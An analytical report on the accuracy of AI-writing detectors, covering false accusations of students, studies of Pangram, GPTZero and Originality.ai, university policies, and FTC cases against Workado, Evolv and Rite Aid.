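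These cases suggest that instructors usually drop the accuracy label when they refer a case, reporting that "this student used AI" instead of "the software attributes this text to AI". Sometimes the label has already been changed by then. ACU's guidance described the tool as identifying AI text "with 98 per cent confidence", which an instructor could easily read as a 2% chance that a given flag is wrong. That chance can't be calculated from a false positive rate without also knowing the base rate, the share of submissions that are AI-written.

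University hearings do not reliably make up for a missing warning about a detector's accuracy. In July 2025, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use in *AI and academic misconduct*. In one case, a panel gave an autistic student a mark of zero. The panel had not relied on the software's report alone. It had also compared the essay with the student's other work, as detector guidance usually recommends. But it did not share all of that evidence with the student or deal properly with the student's planning notes. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

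In another case, Turnitin's flag led to a viva, an oral examination about the work. The student said they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) adds that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. A third student faced stronger evidence because the essay contained references that did not exist. The OIA was still concerned that the university had not explained why it rejected the student's earlier drafts and corrected sources, and the university agreed to reconsider the case.

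The OIA reviews only a small number of complaints about AI, so its cases show how a process can fail but not how often. Students tended to complain when a university had not explained its conclusion or given them a fair chance to respond. The OIA's *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* asks universities to decide on the balance of probability and to give clear reasons. A panel that follows this standard has to judge how probable misconduct is given a flag, which Turnitin's percentage does not measure.

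### The numbers universities gave

When Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector, it noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. Had the detector existed then, it could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them at its claimed false positive rate of 1%. Washington State University made a similar estimate when it cancelled its subscription in February 2026. Vice Provost Bill Davis wrote in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), that Turnitin had analysed 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024, so a 1% rate would mean about 1,485 false flags.

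Both universities estimated their totals of 750 and 1,485 wrongly flagged essays by multiplying the number of submissions by an assumed false-positive rate, not by identifying actual cases. The method also treats every submission as human-written, which was nearly true in 2022 and much less so by late 2024. If AI had written a fifth of WSU's assessments, the same rate would have produced about 1,190 false flags. The true rate could be higher or lower than assumed. Turnitin claimed less than 1% for scores above 20%, while Davis attributed a rate of 1–2% to the company and noted that other studies had found higher rates, especially for neurodivergent students and second-language writers.

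Nor do these totals show how far an instructor can trust a flag. Turnitin's early figures allow a rough answer. By mid-May 2023 the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions, of which 9.6% scored above 20%. If fewer than 1% of human-written documents cross that line, then false flags made up less than 1% of all submissions, and so at most

1 / 9.6 ≈ 10%

of the flags. At least nine in ten flagged documents would then have contained AI text. The calculation needs no guess at the base rate, but it depends entirely on the company's own error rate and on an average over all writers. In a course where only 3% of essays scored above 20%, the same reasoning would allow a third of the flags to be wrong. And even a 10% share would have meant up to 385,000 false flags in the detector's first six weeks.

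Even a correct flag doesn't prove cheating. Turnitin pointed out that its totals of flagged work included assignments for which teachers had allowed or even required AI.

Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI cases before WSU's Academic Integrity Hearing Boards ended in a finding of "not responsible", which Davis attributes to instructors submitting a detector result with no supporting evidence. The boards ruled on the evidence they had, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the accused students were innocent. It does show that many instructors ignored WSU's existing rule against relying on a detector alone. The boards enforced that rule only after students had been accused and gone through a hearing.

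Some WSU faculty thought the university had drawn the wrong conclusion. A post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* complains that the memo based the cancellation largely on a misuse that WSU had already prohibited. Some instructors had used the score only as a reason to look more closely. WSU could have tried a smaller remedy before removing the tool, such as having the integrity office return any referral that contained only a score. Students in those cases would have avoided a hearing, though they might still have received an initial email accusing them.

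### Who bears the errors

A detector with a 1% false positive rate can wrongly flag some students more often than others. If errors were independent, a student who submitted 40 essays during a degree would have about a 33% chance of at least one false flag. But a writing style that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again, so fewer students are wrongly flagged than independence would imply, and some are flagged repeatedly. The autistic student in the OIA's case had already been cleared after another essay was flagged. The student took the earlier flag as a sign that the software was biased against their writing style, but the panel might have taken it as part of a pattern of cheating.

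The best-known evidence of unequal errors is still a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61% on essays by non-native English writers. These essays were practice for the TOEFL, an English test, while the comparison essays were by American eighth-graders, so the two groups differed in age and task as well as first language. The sample was small, and the study did not test Turnitin's detector. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin later reported that its detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts under its 300-word minimum.

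That reply came from the company selling the detector, but it is a reasonable objection to applying the 61% figure to full-length essays. In a November 2026 Newsweek opinion piece, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach, a former developer of plagiarism software, still presented the figure as evidence that detectors fail. The products it describes are no longer current, and recent tests of commercial detectors have measured far lower error rates.

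For autistic writers, the evidence points the same way but is much weaker. Chambers and Kelley found that OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people slightly more often than posts from 12 general forums on similar personal topics, using one post per author. Because the detector flagged short posts more often and the autism forums had shorter posts, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, with the detector flagging 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of posts from the general forums.

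That is a difference of five flags per 1,000 posts. The posts from autism forums were slightly less predictable on average, so the usual explanation, that detectors mistake predictable prose for AI writing, doesn't obviously account for the difference. The researchers also could not confirm who was autistic, and some autistic people surely wrote in the general forums, which would shrink the measured difference. The study tested Reddit posts rather than university essays, and it used a detector built for GPT-2, which universities are unlikely to be using. Its results justify testing current detectors on autistic students' coursework, but a panel can't use them to decide how much to discount a Turnitin score.

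How easily a student can contest a false flag matters as much as how often one occurs. At WSU, instructors could see the detector's result but students could not, so students had no chance to raise a problem before the instructor did. In one OIA case, an international student said they could no longer remember their work well because so much time had passed between submission and viva. The university took the student's poor answers as a sign that they hadn't written the work, and the OIA upheld the student's complaint. Many families can't afford to hire a lawyer over a compulsory workshop, as Newby's parents did.

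### The case for keeping a detector

Without a detector, instructors still suspect students, and they are sometimes wrong too. Davis cites research in which even people experienced with AI wrongly judged 4% or more of human texts to be AI-written, and concludes that suspicion alone can't support a finding. But the same evidence supports keeping the software. If a detector's false positive rate is below 1%, removing it may leave students to the judgement of people who make more mistakes and don't publish their error rates. The two figures come from different tests on different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

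Universities that keep detectors mostly treat the result as one indicator among several. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* advises staff to use it on texts over 300 words, concentrate on scores of 20% or more and be careful in disciplines that call for formulaic prose. The University of Wisconsin-Whitewater (2026) calls a detection result "one data point" and reminds staff that its misconduct rules require several forms of evidence. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* recommends using a high score to start a conversation with the student. Detectors may also deter some cheating. In *A brief update*, Mills, a teacher who still uses detection among other methods, quotes one student who thought Turnitin and a tool that records the writing process were good at preventing AI use, and another who doubted that detection was always accurate.

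This approach depends on the quality of the other evidence. ACU's list of further signs of AI use included invented references, which are hard to explain innocently, but also an absence of typing errors, which any careful student aims for. An article on a Newcastle University blog argues that an investigator who has seen the flag will be suspicious of everything they read afterwards. A panel could guard against this by having someone who doesn't know the detector's score compare the essay with the student's earlier work.

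Good investigations also take time that universities may not pay for. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, quotes a tutor who is paid for 30 minutes per essay. A tutor can't read, mark and comment on an essay in that time and also trace its references and interview its author, so the detector's score may largely decide the case regardless of the policy.

Undetected cheating has victims too, though they are harder to identify than a wrongly accused student. Honest students compete for marks with people who did not do the work, and employers and patients rely on degrees that may not reflect what graduates can do. Cheaters may also harm themselves. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students, in which those with unguided access to AI did much better in practice but worse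 in an exam taken without it.

The scale of AI use in student writing is uncertain because the available totals come from detectors. In Turnitin's data for October 2025 to April 2026, 19.4% of submissions from US higher education scored above 80% for AI writing, compared with 9.8% in the UK and 10.2% in Australia (Mitchell, *US students lead AI writing use, Turnitin report finds*, 2026). Turnitin's press release, *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), calls this outsourcing, but a score doesn't show whether a student broke a rule or had a teacher's permission to use AI. Even if most of the use was permitted, the rest would be far more cases than any integrity office could hear.

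### University policy in 2026

Ansari coded 55 policy documents from universities and other bodies by their position on detection:

| Position on detectors | Documents |
|---|---|
| No position | 32 |
| Avoid or ban | 16 |
| Use as an indicator only | 5 |
| Prevent AI use with locked-down software | 1 |
| Require | 1 |

Of the 23 documents that take a position, 16 reject detectors. The sample can't show what share of universities reject them, because Ansari chose the documents for variety. Nearly half are British, nine come from King's College London alone, and about ten are publishers' rules for authors. A language model proposed the codes, and Ansari checked them without a second coder. The documents also record only policy, and the ACU and WSU cases show how far practice can depart from it.

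Several universities have also decided against relying on detectors. In *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), the University of Waterloo in Canada announced that it would drop the tool from September 2025, citing unreliability and bias. The University of Oxford says in *The question of AI detection* that it endorses no detector for academic decisions. In *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, Mashabane (2026) found that the South African universities of Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Free State had dropped detectors or were about to, and that the University of the Witwatersrand had never used them. Witwatersrand said it would reconsider if sufficiently accurate tools appeared. Several other South African universities kept detectors as supporting information, including North-West University, which cited an accuracy rate of over 98% and a false positive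 rate below 1%.

Many universities that reject detectors are redesigning their assessments so that they don't need to establish who wrote an essay at home. England's regulator, the Office for Students, is pushing in that direction. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the regulator expects assessments to be secure, which in many cases will mean testing without AI. *Making AI work for students* (2026), the regulator's research with the training body Advance HE, drew on 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach, it found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own.

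A supervised exam removes most of the uncertainty about authorship, but it can't test everything a long essay does. The WSU faculty who objected to losing the detector said that only some programmes could switch to in-person assessment, and they were most worried about writing-heavy online courses.

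## Newer detectors with low measured error rates

By 2026 the best commercial detectors made far fewer mistakes than the classifier OpenAI had withdrawn. The leading one comes from Pangram, which Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded in 2023, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Pangram advertises accuracy above 99.9% on its home page, *AI Detector*, and reports a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 in its technical documentation. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 9 in 100 human texts. If Pangram's false positive rate holds in use, OpenAI's main stated reason for not releasing a detector mostly no longer applies.

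Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* attributes the improvement to a change in method. Early detectors relied on perplexity and on burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across a text. Pangram instead trains a neural network on human texts and AI versions of them, and repeatedly retrains it on human texts that are hard for it to classify. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPTZero still relies on perplexity and burstiness, according to the research group Epoch AI, and it has made almost as few false accusations as Pangram in recent tests.

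### Tests on writing of known origin

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020. The passages came from news stories, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in length and content.

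At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Depending on which model had written the AI passages, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of them, GPTZero 0.3% to 2.9% and Originality.ai 2.7% to 37%. A score of 0.5 isn't equivalent across detectors, so Jabarian and Imas also compared them under their policy cap, which sets the same maximum false positive rate for every detector.

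| Detector | AI text missed at a 0.5% cap | AI text missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero met the 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. It had apparently given about 14 human passages the same top score as the AI passages, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 14 also missed all the AI text. At a 1% cap, it did better than Originality.ai on text from three of the four language models. A university that tolerates a 1% false positive rate could therefore reasonably buy a different product from one that tolerates only 0.5%.

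The study probably understates all the detectors' error rates a little. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, and about half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, which may be easy to tell from a modern chatbot's prose. They also tested OpenAI's 2019 detector, which wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on genre, even at its best thresholds. Chambers and Kelley had found that what appears to be the same detector flagged under 2% of Reddit posts, so the difference may partly reflect how each team set it up.

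Epoch AI ran a harder test on the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and took each detector's default verdict. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, about one in ten of the fiction tested. All three detectors caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a plain prompt. When a model was first given five passages by an author and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

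Smaller checks on student work also found low rates of false positives. For *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle ran Pangram on 278 responses that students had written for his courses before ChatGPT, and it rated all of them human. Requarth's *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* describes a Brussels study in which Pangram flagged none of 40 master's theses written before 2019, all by non-native English speakers.

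These samples are too small to confirm Pangram's figure of 1 in 10,000. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 0.15% for Jabarian and Imas's passages and about 1% for Reagle's. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human texts with no false flags. Still, 0.15% would be one-sixtieth of the rate OpenAI published for its classifier.

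Even the claimed error rate can produce many false accusations if an institution checks every piece of student work. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) reports a calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. If students submit 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years and instructors check each one, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would falsely accuse 5% to 10% of students at some point. The share would be smaller if the errors repeatedly affected the same students. Liam Dugan, who studies AI detection at the University of Pennsylvania, told Requarth that some people are wrongly flagged more often than others because "they just happen to write like AI."

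### Writers who sound like AI

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) tries to prove that some such writers must exist for any detector that uses only the text. Earlier proofs compared one distribution of human writing with one of AI writing. Garland gives each student a separate distribution, which the assessor doesn't know.

The proof needs one inequality. A detector's flag rates on two sources can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them, the same quantity that sets the error floor in Schnell's picture of two lotteries. Write *d* for the detection rate and *t* for the distance between a student's writing and the AI's. The student's false positive rate is then at least *d* − *t*. If a share *s* of students lie within distance *t* of the AI, then across the whole student body:

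average false positive rate ≥ *s* × (*d* − *t*)

If 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of AI output and the detector catches 80% of AI text, it must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of human essays, or 750 essays if 10,000 students each submit one. If a university instead requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 1% + 5% = 6% of AI essays.

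The inequality is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on *s* and *t*, which nobody has measured. Garland supports the illustrative values partly with Liang and colleagues' 2023 experiment on essays by non-native English writers. That experiment shows only that the detectors of the time confused those essays with AI text. A better detector might have told the two apart, and Garland concedes that one classifier's failure doesn't prove they overlap.

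The newer tests suggest that the overlap is small, at least for the writing they covered. In Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram caught about 98% of AI text with a false positive rate that was probably no higher than 0.15%. With *t* at 0.05, Garland's formula then gives a maximum *s* of 0.0015 / 0.93, or about 0.16%, so fewer than 2 writers in 1,000 could have been that close to the AI. Students summarising the same article in 500 words might well be closer to it than novelists and restaurant reviewers, because a narrow task leaves both people and models fewer ways to write.

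Epoch AI's imitation test deliberately created overlap between AI and human text, and the detectors missed more AI text as a result. This is consistent with Garland's inequality, in which the minimum false positive rate falls along with the detection rate. A vendor can keep false accusations rare as models improve, but its detector will then catch less and less AI text.

The argument covers a single document, a fixed task and a fixed AI model. It doesn't apply to an assessor who also has drafts, earlier work or an oral exam. Garland recommends that before adopting a detector, a university run it on writing it knows to be human, separately for each type of assignment and each group of students, such as second-language speakers. The university could then find the affected writers without having to estimate *t*.

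### Text that a person wrote and a model polished

Garland's proof and the tests above treat every text as written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. Much current writing is a mixture of the two, and the newer detectors look much less reliable on mixed text.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015. Of the 336 from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Researchers could have used ChatGPT or a similar tool for the recent abstracts, and nobody recorded who did, so these flags are not confirmed false positives. Each may be a correct detection of an AI draft, a reaction to permitted polishing, or a mistake. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this, yet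 they compare the two rates with vendors' claims of less than 1%, a comparison their data can't support.

Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long words and academic vocabulary, which they say raises the risk of false positives outside the sciences. But theology abstracts from around 2013 presumably used similar vocabulary, and Pangram flagged none of them. Greater use of AI in theology would explain the pattern better, and so would a change in how people write, if they have picked up habits from the AI text they read. Flags caused by such a change would be false positives that tests on older writing can't detect, and almost every low false positive rate published for these detectors comes from such tests.

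Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve its prose. Pangram flagged 80% of the rewritten recent abstracts and GPTZero flagged 49%. They treat this as a stand-in for editing that guidelines allow. However, they asked the model for a general rewrite with at least some changes, which is more than a grammar check, and a journal might reasonably want to know about it.

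The rules are clearer in peer review, where several conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish a review but not to write one. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can tell polished reviews from generated ones. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and asked models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the content. Pangram flagged none of the original reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. On the harder set of polished reviews, which used five models and varied prompts, Pangram labelled 3.1% "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, although both detectors also offer a "mixed" label.

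NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. A 3% error rate would mean about 2,250 wrongful accusations there if every reviewer had polished their review with AI, and fewer if only some had. The risk also depended on which model the reviewer used. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. A conference could ban AI altogether to avoid having to distinguish polished reviews from generated ones, but Pangram rated three-quarters of the polished reviews as human, so it would miss most reviewers who broke the ban by polishing.

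Saha and colleagues use these results to question a widely reported claim about another conference. Pangram had announced that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, which is 15,899 reviews according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop*. Mislabelled polishing can explain only a small part of that total. Even if every reviewer had polished their review with AI, an error rate of 3.1% would produce only about 2,350 false flags. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's own notes are a more serious problem. Pangram labelled 93% of these "AI" in the harder set, though the judgements in them were human. They may make up an unknown share of the 21%. Most conferences would still forbid them, but they are different from reviews by people who never read the paper.

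The 3% rate doesn't apply to long documents either. When NeurIPS screened its position papers in 2026, it used the share of each paper's 100-word windows that Pangram flagged, along with authors' declarations and other checks. If errors in different windows were independent, a merely polished paper would almost never have half its windows flagged. But an author whose style triggers the detector in one window might trigger it in many, and Saha and colleagues had no data on that.

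People who want to evade detection can run AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to look human. Evidence on how well this works is conflicting. When Karr and colleagues used a humanizer called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the AI text. Saha and colleagues used the same product on AI-written reviews, and Pangram still labelled 45% of them "AI" and another 48% "mixed". Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram missed at most 5% of the AI text and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. The texts, settings and detector versions all differed, so an accuracy label with a single figure for evasion would be misleading.

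### Uptake in publishing and the press

Publishers and readers have begun to act on Pangram's verdicts about named writers. Hachette, one of the largest book publishers, published Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in the UK in November 2025 and planned a US release for 2026. It pulled the book after the New York Times accused Ballard of using AI to write it. Requarth reports that Pangram had flagged the novel. According to The Blog Herald's *Hachette pulled a horror novel from release* (2026), Ballard never admitted using AI and said only that an editor she had worked with might have used it.

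A flag can weigh heavily against other evidence, as it did in a later case. In November 2026 the British literary agent Sara O'Keefe wrote to colleagues about concerns over *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens that had already sold in several countries. In the letter, which Schmidt reposted on Substack, O'Keefe wrote that O'Connor Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but that a "significant question-mark" remained over the book. Pangram was the only one of three detectors to flag it. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write the novel, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

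The two negative results also count as evidence. If those detectors catch nearly all AI-written fiction, as GPTZero did in Jabarian and Imas's test, two misses on a fully AI-written novel would be about as surprising as a false flag from Pangram. The three detectors could disagree because a person wrote the text and a model edited it, or because any of them made an error. The drafts did not save the book, although they are the kind of evidence that universities ask accused students for.

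The amount of text a user submits can also change the verdict. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes a reader's accusation that AI had written part of deBoer's essay. Pangram rated that section, about 300 words long, as 100% AI with high confidence. It rated the whole essay, about 5,000 words including the section, as 100% human with high confidence. DeBoer, who says he never uses AI to write or edit, found that Pangram also rated the section as human when he split it into smaller pieces. Testing many passages and reporting only the one flagged as AI makes a false accusation more likely.

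### Vendors who also supply the evidence

Requarth objects to Pangram partly because it has several roles. Four of its employees and researchers at the University of Maryland co-wrote a preprint that used Pangram to scan 250,000 newspaper articles and reported AI-generated text in 9% of US news. Spero urged publishers to police AI content and posted Pangram's results about individual journalists on X. Pangram also sells screening to publishers and to authors who fear being falsely flagged.

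The preprint's lead author, Jenna Russell, replied that the team reports trends "at an aggregate level" and accuses nobody, but the team's public database labelled individual articles. When James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal reran three of the listed op-eds through Pangram, all three verdicts changed. One went from "mixed" to fully human, and another from "mixed" to fully AI. An update to the detector may explain the changes, but that would not help a writer still named in the database.

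In April 2026, after arguing with Spero online and interviewing independent computer scientists, Requarth withdrew part of his criticism and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even short passages. He was right to, because the evidence no longer depends on the company. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest, and Saha and colleagues, who criticise Pangram's claims, also found no false positives on purely human reviews. Pangram's conflict of interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much of a conference's reviewing is "fully" AI-generated.

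Pangram defends its detector by saying that outside researchers have verified its accuracy and that nobody should treat a flag as final. Spero says the tool should "never be the ending arbiter" but the start of a more thorough investigation. The company's 2024 technical report, which he co-wrote, also discourages using the classifier alone to judge academic integrity. Requarth points out that Spero nevertheless called his posts about one journalist "receipts". Originality.ai's terms of service go further, forbidding the use of a result about a person for any purpose that could have a "legal or material impact" on them. That would rule out most decisions a school or employer might want a detector for.

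In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its service so readers could check what they were reading. Requarth, who now defends the detector's test results, opposes this use. He borrows medicine's distinction between efficacy, how a treatment performs in a controlled trial, and effectiveness, how it performs in ordinary use. Writers can dispute a verdict, but Requarth found no plan by either company to estimate error rates across the platform. Jabarian and Imas had proposed routine public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. Substack's disputes could supply some of the data for such audits, but they would leave out writers who never learned of a flag or could not prove it wrong.

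## US enforcement against false accuracy claims

Companies can sell AI detectors in the United States without prior approval. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is the main federal check on accuracy claims, and it acts after they are made. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An accuracy claim is deceptive if it is false or misleading, or if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The FTC therefore doesn't have to measure a product's true error rate. A company with no evidence, or only evidence about some other use, has broken the law even if its figure turns out to be right.

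### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered an AI-text detector to marketers, students and other writers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised that the tool could tell human from AI text with 98.3% accuracy, whether the AI text came from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. It also said that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. In one advertisement, Workado presented false positives as a selling point, saying that the detector was good enough to flag human writing that sounded robotic.

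Workado used a free model from Hugging Face that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on academic and non-academic text and posted the results online. Workado advertised the academic result, 98.3%, although few of its customers needed to check academic text. It ran no tests on the kind of writing they submitted.

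On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the settlement in April 2025, it described 53% as the detector's accuracy, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% was the detection rate. If both figures come from the same test and half the texts in it were human, the false positive rate was about 4%:

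2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8% of human texts correctly cleared

A flag would then multiply the odds that AI wrote a text by about 13, while a coin toss would leave them unchanged. The complaint used the coin-toss comparison more narrowly, for customers who wanted to know whether their own AI-written copy would be detected. The comparison is fair for those customers because only the detection rate matters to them.

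Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, lasts 20 years and covers any product Workado sells for detecting AI-generated text or images. Each time Workado makes a claim about such a product's effectiveness, it must have reliable, timely evidence produced objectively by qualified people. The timeliness requirement suits detectors well because a new language model can make last year's test results obsolete.

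The order also requires Workado to keep records of any test it relies on, including the test data, the steps taken to keep training texts out of the test, the reasons the test suits the product's expected uses, and the counts of each type of error. Workado must keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints. These records would make a good accuracy label, but the company has to show them only to the FTC. It must also report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. Workado was not fined for the original claim, but each breach of the order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

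Workado had to email its subscribers within 180 days, but not people who had used the free version, which had been online since at least November 2022. The email, which the FTC drafted, says that the agency found no proof for the 98% claim and that Workado has stopped making it. It leaves out the 74.5% and 53.2% figures, so subscribers can't tell how far to trust old results. It ends with the hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". Subscribers got no refund, and the order offers nothing to writers who were wrongly accused because the tool flagged their work.

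Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to go further and require independent testing of the detector. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the tool's efficacy on its website and tell customers they could cancel. The FTC refused, saying its ban on unsupported claims was sufficient.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

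Evolv sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons under people's clothes and in their bags. More than 800 schools had them when the FTC sued the company in November 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

People outside the company had found the problems years earlier. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 test at a football stadium in Ohio in which the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time. In October 2022 a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. NBC Chicago later reported stabbings at several schools that had installed the scanners.

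After the October 2022 stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the students without weapons set it off, a school of 1,000 would have to stop about 500 students every morning. Making any detector more sensitive increases both detections and false alarms, but Evolv had advertised a high detection rate with few false alarms.

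Evolv also advertised an outside test report as fully independent. The FTC alleged that the company had helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to Sports Litigation Alert, the report was cut from 52 pages to 25 for publication. A rule requiring independent testing, like the one the two groups wanted for Workado, would therefore also have to stop vendors from editing the results.

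The settlement, which the court approved in December 2024, requires Evolv to have reliable evidence for any claim about its products' performance. It also let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) limits this right to schools and districts that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excludes those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The FTC presumably reasoned that most of the excluded buyers had seen how the scanners performed before committing.

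Evolv had to email the eligible schools within a week, and follow up by post with any that didn't appear to have opened the email. Schools then had 60 days to cancel. The notice said that the FTC considered some marketing claims misleading, but it didn't identify those claims or give detection or false alarm rates. A school that cancelled owed nothing for the remaining term but got no refund for the time before. The settlement paid nothing to students who had been searched after false alarms or injured by weapons the scanners missed.

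Limits on the FTC's powers partly explain the lack of refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency later used against Evolv permits orders about present and future conduct, not repayment for past violations. Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, thought that even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argues that it went too far.

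Evolv said of the settlement that the FTC had objected to its past marketing and had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The FTC had in fact alleged that the scanners missed weapons, but the order restricts only what Evolv may claim, and the company can keep selling the same machines. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, some of them in education, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

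### Rite Aid and the duties of the user

The third case, which involved no accuracy claim, concerned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 it used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The software compared each shopper's face with a database of at least tens of thousands of images and alerted staff when a match scored above a threshold. For most entries, staff were instructed to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

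The FTC (2023) accused Rite Aid of never testing the accuracy of its facial recognition system, before or after introducing it, and of not asking its two suppliers for test results. One supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the other's alerts carried a warning that a match was only "PROBABLE". Staff generally didn't see the confidence score behind an alert, and their training barely mentioned false positives, if at all.

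Searching a large database makes false matches more likely, even with accurate software. If the chance of wrongly matching a shopper to any one image were one in a million, and errors were independent, a database of 20,000 images would produce alerts for about 2% of innocent shoppers. Rite Aid made the problem worse by using blurry and badly lit pictures. One image from a store in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

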